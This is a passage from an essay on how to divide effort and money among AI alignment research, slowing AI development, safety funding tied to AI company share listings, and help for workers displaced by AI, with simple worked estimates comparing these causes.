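With *M* at 20% and *A* at 60%, the chance of success is 12%. Raising *M* by ten percentage points increases it to 18%, while raising *A* by ten points increases it only to 14%. But if the money needed to raise *M* by ten points could instead raise *A* by 40, success would reach 20% and economic work would be the better buy. The choice therefore depends on how much an extra dollar would change each number, which nobody has measured. Slowing AI could raise both numbers, because researchers would have more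 time and developers would lose less by being careful.

On this view, a permanent ranking looks unwise. Before publishing *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the question in private and revised their arguments. They say they persuaded each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot". Carlsmith also supports substantial effort on both, and rejects giving up on technical progress to focus almost entirely on restraint.

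The best use of a person's time also depends on their skills. An economist who knows how to design insurance may do more good by drafting liability rules than by learning to study neural networks. Someone who already knows how to detect deception in a model would probably do more good in technical work. A small team of good lawyers could be the most valuable addition to a field full of engineers, because the field has so few lawyers.

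For technical researchers, the choice of employer can matter as much as the choice of subject. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes two plans. The first, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), asks employees who think their company is reckless to leave and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers to keep open a second plan, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, then use their lead to make powerful AI safer before releasing it. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this plan amounts to the same race that less scrupulous people want. A researcher who joins a leading company may therefore improve its safeguards while also strengthening the race.

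Safety research faces a similar difficulty with funding, much of which depends on the AI industry's success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that $40 billion a year of possible future funding depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI has delayed. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen if frontier developers lost 80% of their value within two years. A donor with $10 billion in these companies' shares would have $2 billion left. One person whose comments Chen published thought this might be tolerable, since safety funding would be much less valuable in such a world.

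The dependence also gives donors a financial reason to prefer research that lets the companies keep growing. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, has grown too close to AI companies. This conflict of interest does not make the research wrong, but it is a good reason to seek some funding from governments and from donors who own no AI shares.

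### Should jobs and present harms come first?

Some critics would put additional money into problems other than loss of control or the AI race. Hazra and colleagues, for example, argue that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's working lives. They cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. They recommend better unemployment insurance, retraining, royalties for people whose work trains AI and a larger role for workers in making policy.

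They do not dismiss catastrophe, but they argue against focusing only on catastrophic risks, because inequality, weaker education and concentrated power could build up until society breaks down. They also think that people's judgements of distant catastrophes can be biased and poorly founded. They describe another objection, that labour policies might soon be out of date, so researchers should concentrate on keeping AI under meaningful human control. They do not answer it directly, but unemployment insurance seems less likely to become outdated than most labour policies, because it helps people who lose their jobs whatever the technology does next.

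Whether job losses or an AI catastrophe is the larger expected harm depends on the chance of catastrophe. If job losses from AI cost 10% of people $60,000 a year for three years, the average loss is $18,000 per person, which is equivalent to a 0.18% risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 0.18% should therefore consider job losses the larger problem, while someone who puts it at 5% should consider them much smaller. Even at 5%, a programme that reliably helps displaced workers could deserve funding before a safety project that is unlikely to work.

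The two causes can also conflict. Hazra and colleagues doubt that slowing AI would work, and they want more competition and models that anyone can inspect and use. That might protect workers from a few dominant companies, but it could also add competitors to the race to develop AI and make dangerous models harder to control. Other labour policies, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, neither speed up AI development nor weaken its safeguards, so governments can adopt them without first deciding which danger is greater.
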